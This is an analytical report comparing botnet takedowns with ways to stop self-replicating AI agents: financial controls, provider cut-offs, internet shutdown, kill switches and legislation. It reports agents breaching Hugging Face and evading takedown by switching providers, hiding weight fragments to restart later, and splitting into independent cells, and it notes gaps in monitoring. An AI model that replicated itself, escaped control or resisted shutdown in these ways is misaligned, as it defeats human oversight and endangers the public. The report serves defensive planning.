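| Botnet with an operator (Emotet) | People | May end it, if nobody else has the code |
| Botnet without an operator (Conficker, Mozi) | Nobody | None, as nobody runs it |
| Agents with an operator | People and the agents | Removes his help and money, but the agents may continue |
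| Agents without an operator | The agents | None, as nobody runs them |

The botnet record probably understates the problem most in the last row, but the evidence for this is thin. Arrests were only weakly associated with lasting success among the botnets compared earlier, and no known agents have run unattended long enough to show that they would keep pursuing a goal.

Operators also give up, as about half of the targeted booter operators did after the first wave of seizures. Agents wouldn't stop for fear of prison, but they might drift from their original goal. Part of an agent's goal is usually text that it can edit, and small changes could add up over many generations of copies. The result could be more dangerous than the original or completely harmless.

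People may still help AI agents that nobody controls. The 2026 essay *personality self replicators*, published on a forum for AI safety research, predicts that some people will help such agents for money, out of ideology or because an agent persuaded them. It mentions a developer who wants to release self-replicating agents on purpose. Police could arrest these helpers, which might greatly hinder agents that need somebody to open a bank account or install a processor.

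### Does a population need an income?

Servers were a small expense for the Emotet group, but computing could be by far the largest expense for AI agents that rent processors, so a loss of income would hurt the agents more.

Suppose that each copy earns r dollars a day, pays c dollars a day for its processor and needs s dollars to set up another copy. If the agents reinvest everything, the population grows at a daily rate of

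(r − c) / s

At $2 an hour, a processor costs $48 a day to rent (c). If an agent earns $60 a day (r) and starting another agent costs $120 (s), the population grows by 10 percent a day and doubles in about a week. If banks and cryptocurrency exchanges then block a quarter of each agent's income, r falls to $45, which no longer covers the rent, and the population shrinks. Financial controls could therefore work without blocking all income, as long as agents earn only slightly more than they spend.

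These figures are invented, because nobody seems to have published reliable earnings for unsupervised agents. *personality self replicators* describes attempts to earn money through prediction markets, small freelance jobs and new cryptocurrency tokens. Many fail and some succeed, but real profits are hard to distinguish from advertising. The essay also suggests that agents could issue new tokens faster than authorities could shut old ones down. New tokens would help the agents only if somebody exchanged them for computing power or for money to buy it.

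Agents that break into computers don't have to rent them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory worm that runs an openly available model on the machines it infects, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing extra. Botnets have always used their victims' machines in the same way. Cutting off money would do little to stop such a worm, though it could still discourage someone from releasing one for profit.

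### How large is a copy?

An agent that doesn't want to depend on a provider must carry its model with it. 

A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 13.5 gigabytes, which is 135,000 times the size of a 100-kilobyte bot program.

| Software | Size | Time to copy at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Simple bot program | 100 KB | Under a hundredth of a second |
| WannaCry's main file | 3.6 MB | 0.3 seconds |
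| Model with 27 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes |
| The same model, 16 bits each | 54 GB | 72 minutes |
| Model with a trillion parameters, 4 bits each | 500 GB | 11 hours |

Running the model is a bigger obstacle than copying it. For each token a language model writes, the processor has to read nearly all of the model's weights from memory. The maximum speed is therefore roughly the memory's reading speed divided by the size of the file. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, reads about 2,000 gigabytes a second, which allows almost 150 tokens a second for a 13.5-gigabyte model. A desktop computer that reads 80 gigabytes a second would produce about six. A typical security camera couldn't hold the file. Some models read only part of their weights for each token, so they run faster on weak hardware, but they are no quicker to copy.

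In Palisade Research's tests, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran a model of this size on a single A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Each successful copy then worked without any outside service, so defenders would have to disable every copy. But such machines are expensive, and someone is likely to notice when one is being used without permission.

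Dubber and Lazar contrast software with physical weapons, which run out of fuel and ammunition. AI agents also depend on supplies, in their case processors and electricity, so the contrast is weaker for them than it looks.

The worm that Guan and colleagues built uses one of several ways around the size problem. Infected machines with suitable processors run the model and answer requests from smaller infected devices that can't run it. One processor can support many devices, which makes the population larger. But the machines that run the model are also better targets for defenders, since the smaller devices can't plan anything once they lose contact with all of them. Sality's super peers were a weak point for a similar reason.

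Dubber and Lazar suggest splitting a model across many machines. Suppose that 20 home computers each hold one part, and each is online 95 percent of the time. All 20 would be online together only 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). If two computers held each part, a complete set would be available 95 percent of the time ((1 − 0.05²)^20). Spare copies therefore solve the reliability problem, but the model would still be slow. Each token has to pass through all 20 parts in turn, which would take a second at 50 milliseconds per step, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 17 minutes. Dubber and Lazar accept that these delays limit what the agent could do, but regard them as an engineering problem.

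They also doubt that large transfers would give the agents away, and list several data thefts in which hundreds of gigabytes left company networks before the thefts were detected. These cases show that monitoring is poor, but they are less informative about a model that runs for months, because it keeps using power and processor time after a data theft would have ended.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster of processors. That seems right for a single copy, since one small cluster is easy to miss, but thousands of copies might not find enough such clusters. This hardware limit is getting weaker, though, as the tests on household devices showed.

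### Agents that copy only their instructions

An agent can avoid the size problem by not copying the model. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, stores details specific to each agent, such as its name, personality and aims, in a few text files. *personality self replicators* puts these files at around 50 kilobytes, half the size of the bot in the table above. The rest of the program is free to download.

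In the essay's harmless example, a user asks her agent to copy itself. The agent logs in to a cloud company with her credentials, rents a server, downloads OpenClaw, copies its text files to the server and starts the program. There are now two agents with the same personality and aims. Each sends its questions to a model on a company's computers and acts on the answers.

| | Copies its weights | Copies its instructions and rents a model |
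|---|---|---|
| Amount to copy | Gigabytes | About 50 KB, plus any memory files |
| Hardware for each copy | A powerful processor with enough memory | Almost any server |
| Continuing cost | None on stolen machines | Payment for the model, unless access is free or stolen |
| Who can cut it off | Whoever controls each machine | The model provider, the hosting company, payment services |

A company that provides an AI agent's model is in much the same position as a botnet's command server, except that it is on the defenders' side. It sees every request the agent's copies send to the model and can refuse to answer. If all the copies use one provider, that provider could stop them in minutes, provided it can tell their requests from those of millions of ordinary customers. Hosting companies and payment services could also act, and a security flaw in the agent program might let defenders disable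 the copies directly.

Agents could respond by switching providers. *persona self replication experiment* tested whether a personality can survive such a move. The researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to adopt a persona found in online communities. The persona then directed its own transfer to an ordinary copy of GPT-4o and to Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The transfer worked in both cases, and the original had difficulty telling the GPT-4o copy from itself. This is fair evidence that a persona need not depend on one company. It provides little evidence about survival, because a copy can have the right personality and still not be capable enough to earn money or avoid detection.

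Whether cutting off an agent's model provider would stop it depends mostly on how many models are good enough to run it. In early 2026, *personality self replicators* judged that only the most advanced models could run as agents for long periods, which would leave a few companies in control. Open models have since completed whole replication sequences in laboratories. If an open model is good enough, any company with processors can offer it, and defenders would need the cooperation of hundreds of companies instead of a handful. An agent could also rent a strong model and keep a weaker open one in reserve, so losing its provider would make it less capable but wouldn't stop it.

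### Would agents change faster than defenders could react?

Conficker's operators took weeks to respond when their domains were blocked, and Sality's operator could never fix how his old bots chose their peers. An AI agent might respond within minutes. The worm in the Guan study read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended.

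The worm is good evidence that agents can adapt to different targets, but weak evidence that they can adapt to a takedown, because nobody was trying to remove it while it spread. The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence of this, since the agents replaced a message board that OpenAI had taken offline, but they were still running on OpenAI's own computers.

A population of AI agents can also change without any agent planning it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies better at avoiding detection or resisting interference will replace the others. Suppose one copy in a hundred is harder to find, and each takedown removes half of these copies but 90 percent of the rest. The harder-to-find copies would make up about 5 percent of the survivors after one takedown, 20 percent after two and 56 percent after three. Incomplete takedowns could therefore make the remaining population harder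 to remove each time.

Selection works only if copies pass on their differences. Exact copies of a weight file have no differences to pass on, but agents that edit their own instructions could have many. Most random changes would probably make an agent worse, and a population can die out before a useful change appears.

### One weakness in every copy

Bots that work the same way are easier to attack together. The Torpig researchers could predict every bot's next domain because all the bots used the same algorithm, and Sality's bots all accepted unauthenticated peers. Agents that share a model may also share its weaknesses. If defenders know which open model the agents use, they can download it and search for text that makes an agent stop, reveal its location or ignore its instructions. They could make thousands of attempts without alerting the agents. If the agents use a stolen private model,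 its developer could do the same.

Defenders would then have to get the text in front of the agents, for example on web pages the agents are likely to read. If the text stopped an agent 80 percent of the time and each attempt was independent, three attempts would stop about 99 percent of the agents that saw it (1 − 0.2³). But some agents may have instructions or filters that protect them every time, so repeated attempts wouldn't stop them. Researchers regularly find text that makes models misbehave in tests, but nobody appears to have used such text to stop a whole population of agents.

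Agents could use several different models to make a shared flaw less likely, but they would need more storage and more kinds of hardware, and some of the models would be less capable than the best one.

### Several populations with different aims

Once Mirai's code was public, police could catch one operator and still face dozens of others. The same could happen with AI agents, particularly if many people can start them from an open model. If defenders had an independent 90 percent chance of eradicating each of ten agent populations, they would eradicate all ten only about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10).

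Rival botnets also interfere with each other. Mirai removed competing malware from the devices it infected, and AI agents that need scarce processors would have a stronger reason to remove their rivals. They might also report each other to defenders. But TrickBot helped Emotet return because both groups profited, and agents with different aims could make similar bargains. Botnets have both fought and cooperated, so their history is little help in predicting which would be more common among agents.

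### What would defenders have that they lacked against botnets?

Defenders can use AI too, and they have an advantage because they don't need to hide, can buy processors openly and can use unreleased models. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to find and patch weaknesses before an attacker does. AI could also help analysts understand a new agent's methods in hours, whereas people needed weeks to understand some botnets.

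The main problem with Conficker was that many owners didn't install the patch, and better analysis would not have solved that. Even an AI system that found every infected machine would need permission or a court order to change them. It would help most on networks whose owners have agreed to automatic repairs, and least on the neglected machines where malware lasts longest.

Defenders might get more cooperation against agents than they got against botnets. Quarantining infected customers worked well against Mirai, but most internet providers still don't do it, because it annoys customers and the infection mainly hurts other people. If agents were threatening hospitals or power supplies, governments could require quarantine, order data centres to check what they are running, and ban the rental of processors to unidentified customers. *The Closing Window* mentions proposals that go as far as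 shutting down the internet's global infrastructure.

People would accept such measures only if they recognised the danger. They might tolerate a population of agents that spread slowly and did little visible harm, as they tolerated Conficker. By the time the population became dangerous, it could be large enough to make strong measures much more expensive.

### Complete shutdown or containment?

Some AI safety researchers expect agents with roughly human abilities would be very hard to shut down completely. They point to the many gaming and data-centre processors that nobody tracks, and to companies that rent out powerful machines with few identity checks. Agents could pay people to buy hardware or register companies for them. They could also divide into dozens or hundreds of cells with different security methods, so finding one wouldn't expose the others. *The Closing Window* likewise warns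 that shutting down a dangerous self-replicating system "could prove extraordinarily difficult".

Other researchers think scarce hardware and visible payments would contain such agents. They argue that stopping criminals from paying for large amounts of computing is much easier than stopping every online crime, which is hopeless. Running more copies of an agent would also occupy more processors and leave more traces. Legitimate companies would have far more computing power, so rogue agents would struggle to compete with them.

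Much of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Suppose there are 100 independent cells, and defenders have a 95 percent chance of finding and removing each one within a year. On average they would remove 95 cells, but their chance of removing all 100 would be only 0.6 percent (0.95^100). Both sides could accept these numbers, since people who expect rogue agents to persist don't generally claim that the agents would control a large share of the world's processors.

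The outcome then depends on whether the survivors can grow. Five cells need only a little over four doublings to become 100 again. If defenders keep finding cells faster than the agents can create them, the population shrinks to zero. If defenders relax after an apparent success, the population may recover, as several botnets did. The independence assumption also favours the agents, because if all the cells made the same mistake, one discovery could expose them all.

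Even if every agent stopped running, the population might not be gone. Defenders can detect a Conficker bot whenever it contacts a sinkhole, but a weight file on a disconnected disk sends no signal. Agents that run on an open model may not need to preserve the file. In a few of the tests by Air and colleagues, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the attacking machine, although nobody had suggested this. Defenders could remove every running copy of such an agent and still be unable to stop somebody from starting it again. Police have had the same problem with Mirai since 2016.

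The table gives the likely effect of each factor compared with a typical botnet. The confidence ratings are judgements because most of the evidence comes from botnets or laboratory tests.

| Factor | Are agents easier or harder to stop? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No human operator | Harder, if agents can keep a goal and improve without people | Moderate |
| Need for an income | Easier if they rent computing, little difference if they steal it | Moderate |
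| Size and hardware | Easier, but less so as small models improve | High for now, low after a few years |
| Dependence on a model provider | Much easier while few models are good enough | High for now, low after a few years |
| Changing methods during a takedown | Harder | Moderate |
| Similarity among copies | Easier if defenders can study the same model | Low |
| Independent populations | Harder, though rivals may weaken each other | Low |
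| Defenders' use of AI | Probably easier, except on machines nobody may repair | Low |
| Disruption that society would accept | Easier once people recognise a serious danger | Low to moderate |
| Inactive copies | Harder to confirm that none remain | Moderate to high |

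## What plans exist for stopping a widely distributed AI, and would they work?

Most published work on dangerous AI is about prevention, and only a few plans deal with what to do once AI agents are running on many machines outside anyone's control. The most drastic are to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, shut down the internet, or release a second AI to hunt the first. Other plans rely on AI companies switching off their own models. Most of these plans could at best contain the agents, and somebody would still have to find the remaining copies.

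Past botnet takedowns suggest that a plan for stopping a widely distributed AI needs five things: a list of infected machines, a way to reach them, the legal authority to do so, the ability to act before opponents can respond, and someone to clean up afterwards.

### A nuclear pulse

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, examines three last resorts against an AI that has already spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. Vermeer asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice.

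One option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by exploding a nuclear warhead far above the ground. The pulse causes high voltages in wires below, which can destroy electronics. At the maximum field strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna picks up 500 volts. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to a tenth, and the voltage to about 50 volts. Large data centres may be particularly well shielded, and Vermeer sees no practical way to learn how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

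Each nuclear explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. The pulses could also destroy the power grids that people would need to survive and to fight the AI.

The pulse's one advantage over a takedown is that defenders wouldn't need a list of infected machines if they hit everything. With a list, they would need far fewer weapons, but they could also cut the power to the listed data centres instead.

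### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop agents from copying themselves to new machines and coordinating with each other. Vermeer considers three methods:

| Method | What the US would need | How agents might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Make the largest networks withdraw the routes that lead to them | Control of nearly all these networks, most of them probably abroad | Set up routes through smaller networks |
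| Turn off the root servers of the domain name system | Control of 12 organisations, nine of them American | Use numerical addresses, which need no domain names |
| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Access to over 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of cables | Use private links and satellites |

Turning off the root servers looks the most feasible, since the other three organisations that run them are in allied countries. But many networks store copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. Physically disconnecting everything is impossible in the time available, but cutting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

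Even a partial network shutdown could slow the spread of agents that carry their own model. If it cut connection speeds from 100 megabits per second to one, copying a 13.5-gigabyte model would take 30 hours instead of 18 minutes. Agents that rent a model would lose it whenever they couldn't reach the provider.

But shutting down the internet would also take away the defenders' tools. Sinkholes, uninstallers and patches all depend on it, as do hospitals, banks and power companies. Vermeer points out that a shutdown would only contain the AI, and that people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

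### An AI that hunts another AI

Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are more likely to work, although nobody has built them for this purpose and he calls them highly speculative. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the processor time the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue AI and delete it.

Both tools are in effect counter-worms, and there is no good evidence that a counter-worm has ever ended another worm. A hunter/killer AI would have one advantage over Welchia and Hajime, because its makers could run it in whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal or rent its processors. But it might need as much independence as its target to keep up, and people could then lose control of it too. An off switch would help people shut it down after the crisis, but Vermeer warns that the rogue AI might find and use the switch.

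A self-spreading tool would also raise much larger legal problems than the Emotet uninstaller, which went only to already infected computers. It would enter machines in almost every country, including many that the rogue AI had never reached.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide. He deliberately left out local measures and anything that requires long coordination with other countries, so his conclusion does not cover them. Most of the successful botnet takedowns were joint operations against particular servers, domains and people. Vermeer recommends preparing this kind of joint action before a crisis, and he gives no reason to think it would fail.

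### A graded response

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, offers a broader plan. He peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on it, so the two aren't fully independent. His plan covers only incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If it would be impossible, the only remedy is to change the conditions before the incident. If it would be extremely costly, the right response depends on whether an AI is deliberately resisting or several systems have gone out of control by accident.

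Against a deliberate adversary, governments would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had verified that it worked. For accidents, he proposes circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. Both come in three classes of severity:

| Class | Against a deliberate adversary | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
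| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, checkpoints where a person must approve |
| 1 | Cutting networks, denying access to computing | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

This plan would be hard to apply to agents spread like a botnet. Class 1 measures are designed for agents that depend on infrastructure authorities can control, but Gruetzemacher warns that the agents may have moved to consumer devices. He also leaves out detection, verification and most of the international coordination, so he doesn't explain how defenders would get a list of infected machines, which even the best-run takedowns needed.

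It is stronger on cleanup. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops the agents from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat before anyone lifts the restrictions. In his example, an agent hides pieces of its weights on many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that the restrictions are ending, it reassembles and restarts the model. This example is hypothetical, but criminals revived Retadup from forgotten USB sticks with much less planning.

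The other half of the framework is resilience, which includes making severe measures less harmful to people. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a shutdown costs society C, that the uncontrolled AI would cause a loss L, that officials are right about the threat with probability p, and that the shutdown works with probability q. Going ahead is worthwhile on average if

p · q · L > C

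If p is 90 percent and q is 30 percent, a shutdown is justified only if the loss L is at least 3.7 times the shutdown's cost C. Halving that cost, for example with emergency food supplies and backup power, would halve the loss needed to justify a shutdown. Officials could then act earlier, when there were fewer copies to find.

### How AI companies plan to stop their own agents

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced new shutdown procedures. A monitoring system reads the reasoning OpenAI's models write as they work, and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 more minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test if nobody responds, and on tools to halt all tests of a given type at once. Its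 stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

The most useful change is probably the new default, which requires on-call staff to show that an alert is a false alarm before they let a test continue. On 27 June, staff had let the test continue despite an alert.

The time limits are still long compared with how fast the agents acted. On 11 July, agents first read internal settings from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 UTC, and working Hugging Face credentials were on their message board 26 minutes later, so an hour's delay at that stage would have been too long. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, which would have left plenty of time. That is plausible because agents had been writing files to the shared service since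 20 April, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the attack, when it already knew what to look for.

Monitoring can also miss the same behaviour every time. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Half were never caught, and only eight were caught every time. If each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of being caught, only about one attack in a thousand would escape all ten trials (0.5^10). Repeating the same check therefore helps much less than adding a different kind.

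These procedures do well on the first two needs as long as the agents stay on OpenAI's machines, where the company can look up what is running and stop it without a warrant. They can't reach a copy running on somebody else's hardware or an open model that people have already downloaded.

### Who could order a shutdown?

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models and suspend users' access. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. A company could appeal but would have to comply in the meantime. Such an order would be faster than most botnet takedowns, which a judge had to approve first.

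The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it is unclear whether it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. An order to a developer would do little about copies on other people's machines. Congress had not passed the bill by 6 August 2026. On that date, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quoted Lieu, who co-wrote the bill, calling for a vote before the end of the year.

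### Removing the most harmful agents first

Defenders who can't remove every agent can still choose which ones to pursue. Ånestrand (2025) describes this kind of triage in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that branches independently from a better-known one by other authors. The scenario illustrates the idea but isn't evidence that it would work. In the story, somebody releases a capable open model in mid-2026, and about 100,000 uncontrolled agents are running by November. No such population is known to exist.

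About 70 percent of the fictional agents try to earn money, 20 percent wage cyberwarfare, 7 percent have other goals and 3 percent are destructive. Governments consider it too expensive to remove every agent, because that would mean shutting down most of the world's data centres. They pursue the most harmful agents first and shut many down, but never eliminate them all because other agents keep becoming destructive.

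Triage can limit the harm for a while, but only if something else, such as the cost of processors, stops the remaining agents from multiplying. If 1 percent of the 97,000 other agents became destructive each month, and governments removed half of the destructive ones each month, the number of destructive agents would fall from 3,000 and settle at about 1,900 (970 / 0.5). If the whole population grew to a million, as it does in the scenario by early 2027, the same rates would leave about 19,000.

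Triage also depends on recognising harmful agents, and those that hide well would survive longest. Still, police already triage botnets. Operation Endgame targeted loaders because ransomware groups relied on them, while internet providers largely ignored Conficker once it seemed harmless.

### Would a response come in time?

Conficker's opponents held their first joint meeting 74 days after the worm appeared. Sality took far longer, with the takedown coming about nine years after Europol began supporting the investigation in 2017. That delay probably reflects low urgency as much as technical difficulty.

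The table applies some of these response times to an imagined population of agents that starts with one copy and doubles every three days.

| Response | Time taken | Copies by then |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new rule, from detection to a pause | Up to 1 hour | 1 |
| OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face break-in | 9 days | 8 |
| OpenAI shuts down the last version of the model | 18 days | 64 |
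| First joint meeting about Conficker | 74 days | About 27 million |

A shortage of suitable hardware would probably stop the growth long before 27 million. The comparison also makes OpenAI look better than it should, because its agents were on its own computers. Still, a coalition that has to form during the crisis would probably face a much larger population than one that already exists. Much of the early work on Conficker was finding the right people and agreeing who would pay for the domains, which could have been done in advance.

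### What would have to be ready beforehand?

| Need | Preparation | Progress by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A list of machines | Records of where capable models are running | Companies can track their own models; nobody appears to have a list for open ones |
| A way to reach them | Shutdown tools, chips that need permission to run | OpenAI is building tools; the chips are mostly a proposal |
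| Authority | Powers to order shutdowns, agreements between countries | US warrants exist for botnets; the shutdown bill has been introduced |
| Speed | Automatic shutdowns, rehearsed plans | OpenAI has its 30-minute rule; researchers have run exercises |
| Cleanup | Ways to find inactive copies and help owners | Notification exists for botnets; hunter/killer AI is speculative |

The chip proposal would help most with machines that nobody has listed. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested that advanced AI chips should stop working without a valid licence. Defenders could then disable a chip without knowing which agent was using it. But the countries with access to such chips would have to cooperate, and existing versions of the technology need better protection against tampering. The licences also wouldn't affect older processors or the household devices that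 can already run small models.

Governments have little practice in making these decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND has also published a preparedness plan, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). According to Gruetzemacher, the plan emphasises coordination between organisations. Exercises and plans can show who needs to contact whom, but they don't give anyone the power to shut down a data centre in another country.

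Preparations for the side effects of a shutdown seem to be furthest behind. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a catastrophic loss of infrastructure, but Gruetzemacher writes that no state has acted on their findings.
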